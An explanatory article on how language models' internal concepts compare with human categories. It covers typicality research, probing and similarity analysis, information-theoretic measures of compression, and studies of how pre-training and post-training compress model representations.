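# How the internal concepts of AI systems match human concepts, and what compression does to the match

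## What does it mean for an AI system's concepts to match human ones?

Concept alignment is the degree to which two minds or systems group, relate and use things in the same way. A concept here is a mental or computed grouping that treats different things as the same for some purpose. Someone who has the concept "bird" can meet an unfamiliar species and still expect it to lay eggs. The concept leaves out most of the differences between individual robins and keeps what is useful to know about birds in general. This is a form of semantic compression, which maps many different instances to fewer representations while keeping the meaning that matters for some purpose.

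A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It uses the word "bird" much as people do, but it may not group things under that word in the same way. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mention an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. They trace the general problem, that shared words do not guarantee shared concepts, to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist can observe of the speaker's behaviour fits all three.

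### How people form concepts

Typicality is psychologists' term for how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. This idea contrasts with an old tradition in philosophy, which holds that a category has a definition and that everything meeting the definition belongs to the category equally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1975) asked 209 students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well 50 to 60 items fitted their idea of each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture and bird. The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher.

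Typicality also affects how people use and learn categories. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch gathered evidence that people confirm faster that a typical item belongs to its category, name it earlier when listing members, and learn its membership sooner as children. Ordinary English reflects the difference. We can say that a penguin is "technically a bird", but the phrase sounds wrong for a robin. In a sentence about twenty birds twittering on the telephone wires, "sparrows" can replace "birds", but "turkeys" makes the sentence ridiculous.

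Rosch argued that two things shape categories: people want a lot of information for little mental effort, and the attributes they perceive come in clusters. Wings, for example, occur with feathers far more often than with fur. Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that typical members of a category share many attributes with its other members and few with members of neighbouring categories.

People are less consistent about the edges of categories. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked Princeton undergraduates whether things belonged to categories. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends. They also often changed their own answers about such in-between items from one session to the next. Any comparison between an AI system's category boundaries and human ones is therefore somewhat imprecise, because people do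 not entirely agree on where the boundaries are.

These findings describe people's judgments and leave open what people store in memory. One possibility is a prototype, a summary of what the members are like on the whole, though Rosch warned that the typicality findings do not amount to a theory of how minds represent categories. The rival account is exemplar theory, which Medin and Schaffer (1978) set out in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. On their view a person judges a new animal by its similarity to remembered individual animals, and needs no summary at all:

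probability of answering "bird" = (total similarity to remembered birds) ÷ (total similarity to all remembered items)

In Medin and Schaffer's theory, each dimension, such as colour or shape, contributes a number between 0 and 1, and similarity is the product of these numbers, so one serious difference can outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in most respects, but people don't classify it as one. Multiplying also gives extra weight to remembered examples that closely resemble the new one. Suppose every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5. An animal that differs in one respect from one remembered bird and in three respects from another has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An animal that differs in two respects from each bird has a total of only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, although both animals have four mismatches. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic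 faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their theory fitted people's choices better than theories that add up the evidence from each dimension, including prototype theory.

Both accounts can explain why a robin is rated a more typical bird than a penguin, since a robin is close to the summary of birds and also resembles many remembered birds. Two minds, or a mind and a machine, could therefore give the same typicality ratings while storing quite different things.

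### How a language model represents a word

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. An input table holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. Researchers call such a list an embedding when they treat it as a point in space, which lets them measure the distance between "robin" and "sparrow". The embeddings in the input table are static, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

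The model then passes the numbers through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, which is how "river" can affect the numbers for "bank". The other part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe the result as a running sum. Leaving out some technical detail:

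numbers after a layer = numbers before it + attention output + perceptron output

At layer 20, the list for "bank" is the original embedding plus everything twenty layers have added. It is now a contextual embedding, so it differs between the river sentence and the loan sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

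These internal representations don't come with labels. Training adjusts the model's numbers to improve its predictions, without assigning a place to "bird" or recording where such a grouping ends up. Researchers have to search afterwards for features, which are directions or patterns in the network's activity that respond to one kind of thing. Some of what the network computes may have no human name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not correspond to any category people can describe, and they note that most research looks only for concepts people can describe. A grouping might also be clear at one layer and hard to distinguish at another, so any description of "the model's concept of a bird" depends on the layer, the surrounding text and the way of measuring that researchers choose.

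### Boundaries, inner structure and use

An AI system can match people in where it draws the boundaries of a concept, in the concept's inner structure, or in its use.

A concept's boundaries match when the system and people group the same things together. For "bird", both should include robins, sparrows, ostriches and penguins, and exclude bats and butterflies. Its inner structure matches when the members are related in the same way for both, so that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and a sparrow is more similar to a robin than to an ostrich. Its use matches when the grouping supports the same inferences and actions. For example, people more readily expect other birds to have some substance in their blood if they learn that robins have it than if they learn that penguins do.

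A program could sort every species in a zoo correctly and still place the penguin at the centre of the birds in its internal space and the robin near the edge, perhaps because most of its training text about birds came from Antarctic expeditions. Its bird category would have the same boundaries as the human one but a different inner structure, since people see the robin as the more typical bird. Checking its list of birds would not reveal the difference, but asking it for "a few birds on a telephone wire" might, because it could respond with penguins.

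Now imagine another program that, like people, represents robins as typical birds and penguins as atypical ones. A keeper asks it to plan an enclosure for robins, and it leaves off the roof. The program's internal activity contains the human-like grouping, but the computation that produces the plan doesn't use it. This is a difficult case for safety because an inspection of the representation would have found nothing wrong.

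These are not successive steps leading up to use, because a system might draw all the human inferences from an internal arrangement unlike anything in a person's head. The distinctions are also not sharp, since sorting is itself a way of using a concept. The way people structure concepts changes with context, so a match in one task may not hold in another. For example, people judge grey to be closer to white when they think of hair, and closer to black when they think of clouds.

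### How researchers look for a match

The most direct way to check whether category boundaries match is clustering. A researcher takes the embeddings of several hundred words and runs an algorithm such as k-means, which divides them into a chosen number of groups so that each embedding lies nearest the centre of its own group. The researcher then scores how well the groups overlap with human categories, correcting for chance overlap. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) did this with the items from Rosch's studies. It tested typicality separately, by ranking items by how close their embeddings lie to that of the category name (for example, whether "robin" is closer to "bird" than "penguin" is) and comparing the order with people's ratings.

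A good clustering score shows that distances at that layer reflect the human boundaries. It does not show that the model sorts anything into groups, since the researcher supplied both the algorithm and the number of groups. Nor does a poor score prove that a distinction is absent. K-means weighs all the dimensions together, so variation in most of them could hide a clear distinction between birds and other animals that occupies only a few.

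A probe, which is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal activity, can find a distinction of that sort. For "bird", the researcher would collect the activity for many sentences about animals, mark which ones concern birds, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this difference between presence and use as well established. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports a concern that complicated probes in particular may infer features that the original network never uses.

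A probe can also detect something other than the intended concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes failed on negated statements, even after training on the positive versions together with other negative examples. They had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the training examples. A bird probe could similarly detect flying things instead of birds, and a test set without penguins or bats would not reveal the error.

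Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. *Representation in large language models* allows that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong evidence of absence, though later work could overturn it. The two positions are compatible because many failed probes are stronger evidence of absence than one weak probe.

To test whether a model uses a concept that is present in its activity, researchers have to intervene. They can find a direction in the activity that separates two kinds of input, add a multiple of it while the model is running, and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which intervening on a direction linked to refusing requests strongly changed how often models refused. If adding a multiple of a "bird" direction changed a model's answers about nests and eggs, that would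 be evidence that the direction helps produce those answers. The network might still have other representations of birds.

Comparing inner structure means comparing whole sets of relations, usually with representational similarity analysis. The researcher picks a set of items, measures the distance between every pair in the model, and builds a matching table of distances from people's similarity judgments or brain activity. The score is the rank correlation between the two tables, which is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order. Because the method compares only distances, it works even when one system is a brain and the other a list of numbers. Studies such as *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also estimate a noise ceiling, the best score one could expect given how much people differ from one another.

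The ranks below are invented to illustrate the zoo program with the penguin at its centre. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| robin–sparrow | 1 | 3 |
| robin–penguin | 2 | 1 |
| sparrow–penguin | 3 | 2 |
| sparrow–bat | 4 | 6 |
| robin–bat | 5 | 5 |
| penguin–bat | 6 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.6 over all six pairs but −0.5 over the three pairs of birds. The overall score is positive because both orders put every bird closer to the other birds than to the bat. This agreement about the category's boundary hides the disagreement about its inner structure. A single correlation for a mixed set of items therefore can't support a claim about typicality unless it is broken down by category.

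Similarity tables are an uncertain guide to how systems use their representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that representations with nearly identical geometry supported a task about equally well, but that representations often did equally well on a task while differing in geometry. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simplified enough to analyze exactly, and finds that similarity tables reliably reflect what these networks do only if further constraints force a unique table. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that symmetries in the inputs can also lead equally useful representations to produce different tables. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two systems would behave differently.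 A high score is more informative, but only about what the representations could support, and Rane and colleagues caution that such correspondences do not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

Behavioural tests compare a model's answers with people's without examining the model's internals. Researchers ask the model to rate birds for typicality, pick the odd one out or say what follows from a fact about robins. Outsiders can study many commercial models only this way. Shani and colleagues, for example, had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude because their analysis needed access to embeddings. Behaviour is also the most direct evidence of how a model uses its concepts. But the results cover only the questions asked, and different internal workings can produce the same answers, as the dispute between prototype and exemplar theories shows for people. Rosch's published ratings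 may also well be in a language model's training text, so the model could reproduce them without being able to apply them to other tasks. Questions about an invented disease in robins avoid that problem, because no text records the answer and the model has to work out for itself whether the disease would also affect sparrows, penguins and bats.

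## How can the compression of meaning be measured?

When people or AI systems group things into concepts, they lose some of the detail that sets one thing apart from another. Researchers measure that loss with information theory, a branch of mathematics that grew out of work on telegraphs and telephones. Shannon, who founded the field, treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), and set questions of meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, an extract from an essay on Shannon's theory, notes that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

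Measuring the compression of meaning therefore requires specifying which details matter. Rate-distortion theory uses a measure of error for this, and the information bottleneck uses a variable that the compressed representation should predict.

### Mutual information

Suppose a friend is thinking of one of eight animals, four birds and four mammals, all equally likely. You could identify the animal with three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities, so your uncertainty is 3 bits. If the friend tells you that it is a bird, four animals remain and your uncertainty falls to 2 bits. The category has told you 1 bit about the animal. This is the mutual information between the two:

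I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Learning that something with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits of information, so learning of an event that was certain to happen gives 0 bits. The uncertainty H is the average of this quantity over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The mutual information between an item X and its category C is the uncertainty about the item before you learn its category, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

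I(X;C) is the complexity, or rate, of a set of categories, which is the number of bits they keep about the original items. Low complexity means heavy compression, but not necessarily sensible compression. Any division of the eight animals into two groups of four keeps 1 bit, even one that mixes birds and mammals at random.

### Rate-distortion theory

Some compression loses nothing, as when a zip file restores the original exactly. Lossy compression saves more space by permanently discarding details. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photograph that would take up about 25 megabytes with every pixel's colour recorded in full, but takes up about 3 as a JPEG. The JPEG leaves out fine colour variations that the eye barely registers. What a format can safely leave out depends on who receives the result. An MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the whistle,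 because engineers designed the format for human ears.

Shannon studied lossy compression because no real channel can send a continuous signal, such as speech, exactly. Specifying the exact value of a continuous quantity takes infinitely many bits. He therefore asked for the lowest rate at which a receiver can recover the signal to within some tolerance. Defining that tolerance requires a distortion function, which assigns a number to how undesirable it is to receive one signal when the sender sent another. Shannon's examples include the squared distance between two signals and, for speech, the proportion of words that listeners misinterpret.

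Rate-distortion theory looks for the representation Z of an input X that minimises

I(X;Z) + β × average distortion

In words, this is the number of bits kept about the input, plus a weight β (beta) times the distortion, which is the average error from using the representation in place of the input. The weight sets how many extra bits are worth keeping to reduce the distortion by one unit.

### Eight points on a line

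Suppose eight equally likely items lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13 on a line, such as a scale of size. If we split them into two groups of four and represent each item by its group's mean, the means are 1.5 and 11.5. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item to its group's mean. The squared distances within each group are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, so the distortion is 1.25. Knowing an item's group narrows eight possibilities to four, so the complexity is 1 bit.

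The last three columns give complexity plus β times distortion, and the lowest total in a column marks the best of these four divisions.

| Division | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of eight | 0 | 26.25 | 13.125 | 26.25 | 52.5 |
| Two groups of four | 1 | 1.25 | 1.625 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Four adjacent pairs | 2 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
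| Eight single items | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Splitting the single group in two adds 1 bit and removes 25 units of distortion. Splitting again into pairs adds another bit but removes only 1 more unit. When β, the weight on distortion, is 1, the extra bit and the reduced distortion cancel, so two groups and four pairs tie at 2.25. The pairs are best when β is between 1 and 4, and the two groups are best when it is between 0.04 and 1. Below 0.04 the single group is best, and above 4 the eight single items are. The items themselves don't determine the right weight, just as the nature of animals doesn't determine whether to talk about "birds" or about "robins" and "sparrows".

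The effect of the weight also depends on the units. Doubling every position on the line multiplies every squared distance by four. At β = 1, the two groups would then have a total of 6, and the pairs would have a total of 3, the same as the eight single items. Shani and colleagues apply the same kind of sum to language models' embeddings, with β set to 1 and squared distance in the embedding space as the distortion. The effect of that weight therefore depends on how far apart a model's embeddings lie, and two models' totals are comparable only if their distances are on a common scale.

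### The information bottleneck

Squared distance is a natural choice for points on a line, but the right distance between two animals or two words is less obvious. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that choosing a distortion function arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. They consider it virtually impossible to find the correct function for speech, because what matters to listeners depends on the structure of their auditory system and the sounds they heard early in life.

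Their solution is to name a second variable, the target Y, and to keep whatever helps predict it. If Y is a transcript of the speech, the representation should keep what distinguishes one word from another and can drop the sound of the speaker's voice. If Y is the speaker's identity, the voice is what matters and the words may not be. The information bottleneck minimises

I(X;Z) − β × I(Z;Y)

This is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input, minus a weight times the number of bits it gives about the target. The second term is subtracted because more information about the target is better, whereas more distortion was worse.

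Much depends on the target. A small example has four equally likely animals: a robin, a penguin, a bat and a mouse. The robin and the penguin lay eggs, and the robin and the bat fly.

| Division | Bits about the animal | Bits about egg-laying | Bits about flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robin and penguin / bat and mouse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robin and bat / penguin and mouse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
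| All four separate | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the target is egg-laying and β is 2, dividing the animals into birds and mammals scores 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest and therefore best score. Keeping all four separate predicts egg-laying just as well but scores 0, because it uses an extra bit on a distinction that isn't needed. If the target is flight, as it might be for a zookeeper deciding which enclosures need a roof, the robin should be grouped with the bat. Dividing the animals into birds and mammals then scores 1, which is worse than making no distinction.

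The two middle divisions each keep exactly 1 bit about the animal. Two minds could therefore compress the same things to the same degree and still form different concepts.

Tishby and colleagues also worked out what the best representation looks like for any target. It can assign items to groups with certainty or only with some probability, and the probability of putting an item in a group is proportional to

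(share of all items in the group) × e^(−β × mismatch)

The mismatch between an item and a group is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It compares the target's probabilities given the item with its probabilities given the group. This measure follows from the statistics linking X and Y, so nobody has to choose it. The method groups items that give the same probabilities for the target, however different they are in other ways. Because a group's probabilities depend on its members, the method starts with a provisional assignment, then alternates between updating the groups and updating their probabilities.

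At β = 0 everything falls into a single group, and the groups become finer as β grows. A representation computed from the input can't give more bits about the target than it keeps about the input, so each useful bit adds at least one bit of complexity, and no distinction is worth making until β exceeds 1. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to colour words, where a larger β gives a vocabulary with more colour terms. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow language models through training, with the text that comes next as the target.

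Everyday concepts rarely have one obvious target. People use "bird" to predict nests, eggs and song, and to decide what to put in a garden feeder. Shani and colleagues say they have no external target variable and use similarity within groups instead. Their measure therefore shows how compactly a set of categories divides an embedding space, but doesn't directly show how well the categories serve any human purpose.

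### Is compression the same as understanding?

In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2005) wrote, "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He measures compression by the length of a computer program. On his account, a scientific theory is a program that calculates the facts, and it explains them only to the extent that it is shorter than they are.

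Chaitin traces the idea to a problem that Leibniz raised in 1686. Some equation passes through any finite set of points, even points scattered at random, so finding one doesn't show that the points follow a law. Similarly, any data can be printed out by a program as long as the data, so Chaitin counts only a much shorter program as a theory. Zenil (2019), in *Compression is Comprehension*, also holds that a better model explains more with less. But Chaitin showed that proving a program to be the shortest possible requires a theory about as long as the program. We can therefore measure how much a theory compresses the facts, but we often can't prove that no shorter theory exists.

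Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, accept that understanding and compression are closely connected but deny that they are the same. They compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of observations into three laws, and a stenographer could have copied the same records in shorthand. Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be on later days, while the shorthand predicts only things about the notation.

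On their account, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts are connected, and the model makes compression possible because people don't need to store what they can predict. They measure the total length of a description as

L(M) + L(D|M)

Compression can be measured by adding the length of the model to the length of whatever in the data the model fails to predict. A model compresses the data if this total is shorter than the data alone. For example, an hourly report on whether it is raining takes 24 symbols a day. If you know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, you can send just the hour when the rain starts and any exceptions. The message is shorter because you know something about the weather, which is why Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

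The formula also explains why shortening a list of basic ideas can add more length elsewhere than it saves. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" using a single operation, "not both", written ↑. But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and ordinary reasoning becomes much harder to write down. The reduction is still a discovery for someone studying the structure of logic.

The amount of compression doesn't show which regularities made it possible. A defender of Chaitin could reply that the amount already separates the two cases, because the stenographer's notes would still be far longer than Kepler's laws. That may be true when the records are long enough. But even a zip program uses real patterns, such as repeated strings of letters, without any model of what the text is about. Queloz and Beckmann likewise argue that the useful question about a language model, which a compression score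 can't answer, is whether it has compressed text by capturing regularities in the words, in the grammar or in the world that the words describe.

Queloz and Beckmann also offer an explanation of why human understanding so often takes the form of a few simple principles. A model has to predict well and be small enough to remember and use, but quite untidy models could meet those demands. People also need to show others that they understand, as a doctor does when explaining a diagnosis, and to teach what they understand to students. Both are easier with principles short enough to explain in a conversation. A system that only has to predict well may instead arrive at what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which the predictions are accurate but the model behind them is too complicated to explain. They place many deep learning systems and large climate models in this group.

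Developers train chatbots first to predict text and then to produce responses that people prefer. Conklin describes this switch as a change of the target Y. The second stage can reward clear explanations, but the internal concepts behind them may not be equally simple.

The social explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. Queloz and Beckmann note that simple models are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern, so someone who never taught anybody would still have a reason to prefer them. They also accept that some understanding is hard to put into words, such as a chess grandmaster's sense of a position, and say that the pressure towards simple principles is weaker in some areas. These qualifications make the theory more believable but harder to test. One test would be to give two groups of people the same things to sort, tell only one group that they will have to teach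 their categories to someone else, and see whether that group's categories are simpler.

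## What does training keep and what does it discard?

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, so training favours internal representations that keep information useful for that prediction. Nearly the same words can follow "She sat down on the sofa" and "She sat down on the couch", so representing "sofa" and "couch" almost identically makes the model's predictions only slightly worse. They get slightly worse because a writer who has used "sofa" once will probably use it again. Merging "sofa" with "stove" would make the predictions far worse.

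This makes next-token prediction a form of lossy compression. Conklin explains that training moves the representations of words or facts closer together when they play the same predictive role, even if they look nothing alike, and tends to discard detail that doesn't help prediction.

"Compression" refers to two processes here. Training turns tens of terabytes of text into gigabytes of weights, the adjustable numbers in the model, so the model can't store all its training text verbatim. A trained model may also compress each new text it processes, if its internal representations leave out some of the text's details. Most of the experiments below measure this second kind of compression. It matters for concepts because a network that gives two inputs nearly the same representation will tend to treat them as the same thing.

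### The dispute over two phases of training

The idea that neural networks learn by compressing their inputs is older than today's chatbots. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to networks that label inputs, for example by naming the animal in a picture. Each layer of such a network receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers can't recover information that an earlier one lost. A good layer therefore drops only information that is irrelevant to the label.

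Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that networks must compress in order to generalise, meaning to perform well on new inputs. With a limited number of training examples, we can only estimate how well a representation predicts the label. In the worst case, the error of that estimate grows in proportion to

(number of states the representation can take) ÷ √(number of examples)

Each extra bit that the representation keeps about the input doubles the number of states, which doubles the possible error. The network then needs four times as many examples to bring the error back down.

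In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that compression happens in a separate phase of training. Conklin and colleagues credit this prediction to the 2015 paper, but that paper compares layers with a theoretical limit and doesn't divide training into phases.

In the 2017 experiment, small networks learned to give one of two labels to each of 4,096 input patterns made of 12 yes-or-no values. To measure information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 bins and counted outputs in the same bin as identical. Over 50 runs, the layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data. They then lost information about the input over thousands more passes, in what is called the compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that once a network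 makes few errors, the updates to its weights become almost random, and that this drift removes details the labels don't require. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, however, the compression phase also removed information about the correct label.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) disputed that these findings hold generally. They reproduced the result with the original code, then changed the activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, so many large inputs give nearly the same output. With ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. Saxe and colleagues also obtained compression without random updates, which is evidence against the explanation that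 noise causes it.

In another experiment, only part of the input mattered to the task. Saxe and colleagues found that the networks compressed the irrelevant part while learning the task, not in a later phase. The networks' total information about the input could still keep rising during this time. A network can therefore drop a distinction that its task doesn't need even when a measure of overall compression detects no compression.

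In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic problem with the measurements. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.31 for a robin and 0.32 for a sparrow. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, both outputs fall into the same bin, so the distinction seems lost even though the exact numbers still differ. In a tanh network without internal noise, different inputs almost always produce slightly different outputs. For a finite set of inputs, the true mutual information therefore stays constant throughout training.

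On this account, the earlier experiments had measured clustering, or how closely a network packs its representations of different inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this by adding a little random noise to each neuron, so that fine detail was actually lost. Information about the input then fell as the representations of inputs with the same label bunched together. They also trained a version with its weights constrained in a way that prevented tight clusters. It showed no compression and generalised slightly better, with 98% accuracy on new inputs compared with 97%. This is good evidence that networks don't need this kind of compression to generalise.

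For studying concepts, it may be more useful to measure how a network clusters its inputs than whether it preserves small differences between them. If a network places robins and sparrows close together, its later layers will tend to respond to them alike, whether or not a tiny difference remains.

### Measuring compression in a language model

The binning method needs too much memory for a model with thousands of dimensions and dozens of layers, so Conklin and colleagues used an estimate called soft entropy, which needs less. They scale every representation to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and choose 100 random directions as reference points. They then divide each representation among the reference points, giving larger shares to closer ones. Finally, they average the shares over a large sample of text and calculate the entropy of the result, which is high if the representations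 point in many directions and low if they bunch together.

To find the mutual information between the representations and the current token, the researchers calculate the entropy of each token's representations separately, for example over every occurrence of "bank", and subtract the average from the entropy of all the representations. The representations of "bank" contain a lot of information about the token if they all lie in one small region, and none if they are as scattered as the representations of all words together. The researchers average the results over all layers and report them as a fraction of the highest possible entropy.

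A model's input is the whole preceding text, but most long passages occur only once, so there is nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore "back off" to short sequences. They group the representations by the current token alone, or by the last two, three or four tokens, and treat the text that follows in the same way. With two tokens, every occurrence of "the robin" goes into one group, whatever came before it. Their estimates are reliable for sequences of up to three tokens, but four-token sequences are often too rare.

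Conklin and colleagues applied the method to OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (weights), whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. Early on, the representations gained information about the text that follows. When the model's prediction error began to level off, they started to lose information about the current token while keeping information about the next one. This slow compression took up most of training. The same two phases appeared with other collections of text and with 50 reference points. With three- and four-token sequences, information about the preceding and following text fell together. The researchers suggest this is because both are passages of the same kind of text, so it is hard to compress one without the other.

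The models kept mostly local context, meaning the last few tokens. Across 47 open models, those that scored better on standard tests tended to hold a smaller share of information about the current token and a larger share about the tokens just before it. So in a better model, the representation of "bank" should depend less on the word itself and more on whether "river" or "savings" came before it.

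Model size also affected compression. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model followed the same path as the 7B one, but the 1B model wavered after its first expansion and drifted slowly away from the theoretical limit. Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. The evidence for that threshold is thin. In the Pythia family, the 1.4B model compressed well while the 6.9B model was still expanding late in training. Both had trained on less than a tenth as much text as the OLMo2 models, so the researchers suggest that the larger one was undertrained and the smaller one had less to compress. If so, compression depends on a model's size relative to its training data.

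*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) does report a compression phase in small models, including some below 1 billion parameters. The study measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which representations vary. Effective rank collapsed briefly at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank. This is consistent with the OLMo2 1B result, because representations can concentrate in fewer directions without becoming more efficient at prediction.

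Most of the improvement on trivia questions came during this compression phase, but the weaker directions still mattered. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in OLMo2 7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97% to about 16%. When they removed only those ten, accuracy barely changed from 97%.

More compression doesn't necessarily mean a better representation of meaning, either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the layers of a model. Representations were most compressed in the middle layers. They separated cleanly by meaning only in later layers, where shared words caused fewer errors and the representations had begun to spread out again.

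### Is the compression optimal?

Conklin and colleagues score each model by a ratio that they call optimality:

optimality = information about the following text ÷ information about the preceding text

They compared this score with the average results of the 47 models on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They also measured "preference information" by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which raters had preferred, and estimating how much information the representations contained about whether an answer was the preferred one.

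| Measure | Correlation with average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the preceding text | −0.38 |
| Information about the following text | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Optimality predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not on instruction following (0.07). Preference information predicted instruction following too (0.39). The correlation of 0.76 doesn't show that training on preferences makes models more capable. The preferred answers in the data were often also more accurate, so a model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones would do well on both measures.

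The paper measures "optimal" against a simplified bound, a straight line on which the two kinds of information are equal. The line follows from the rule that a representation can't contain more information about the target than it keeps about the input. The true information bottleneck limit can lie below this line, because even the best representation may need more than one bit about the input for each bit of prediction. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true limit for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

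A model can have a higher optimality, the ratio of its bits of prediction to its bits about the input, simply because it keeps less about the input. Suppose the best possible representation gets 0.9 bits of prediction from 1 bit about the input, and 1.5 bits of prediction from 2. A model that achieved either would be perfectly compressed, but its optimality would be 0.9 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. A model that kept 0.01 bits about the input and used all of it for prediction would have an optimality of 1.

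Back-off weakens the bound further, because the bound holds only for the whole preceding text. A representation of "bank" draws on the entire sentence so far, so it could in principle reveal more about the next token than about the current one. The results are good evidence that OLMo2 7B came to use its information more efficiently for prediction, but weaker evidence that it reached the best possible compression.

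Goldfeld and colleagues' objection also applies here. Sharing representations among 100 reference points is coarse, so detail that seems lost may survive in differences too small for the method to detect. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that they are not estimating the true entropy of a model's representations, and offer their figures for comparing models on the same text.

### How training on human preferences changes what counts as loss

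Pre-training is the initial training on text. Post-training, which often uses people's judgments of answers, changes the target and therefore which details are important to keep. For example, the web contains both right and wrong answers to the question of whether antibiotics cure a cold, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting each about as often as it occurs. If raters consistently prefer the right answer in post-training, the difference between the two becomes much more important, while clues about which forum an answer came from become less important, even though they help predict its next word.

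Measurements partly support this account. Conklin and colleagues found that post-trained Llama models consistently held more preference information than versions without post-training. Among Gemma models, only the most recent generation, Gemma 3, showed a consistent increase. Overall complexity hardly changed, so they suggested that pre-training does the broad compression and post-training edits what remains.

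Whether post-training compresses representations further depends on the method. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose in the first two, when the model learned to imitate example answers and then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell in the third, reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics problems. After this last stage, the model was more likely to solve a set of competition problems within 16 attempts but less likely to solve them within 256, which suggests that it was trying a narrower range of solutions.

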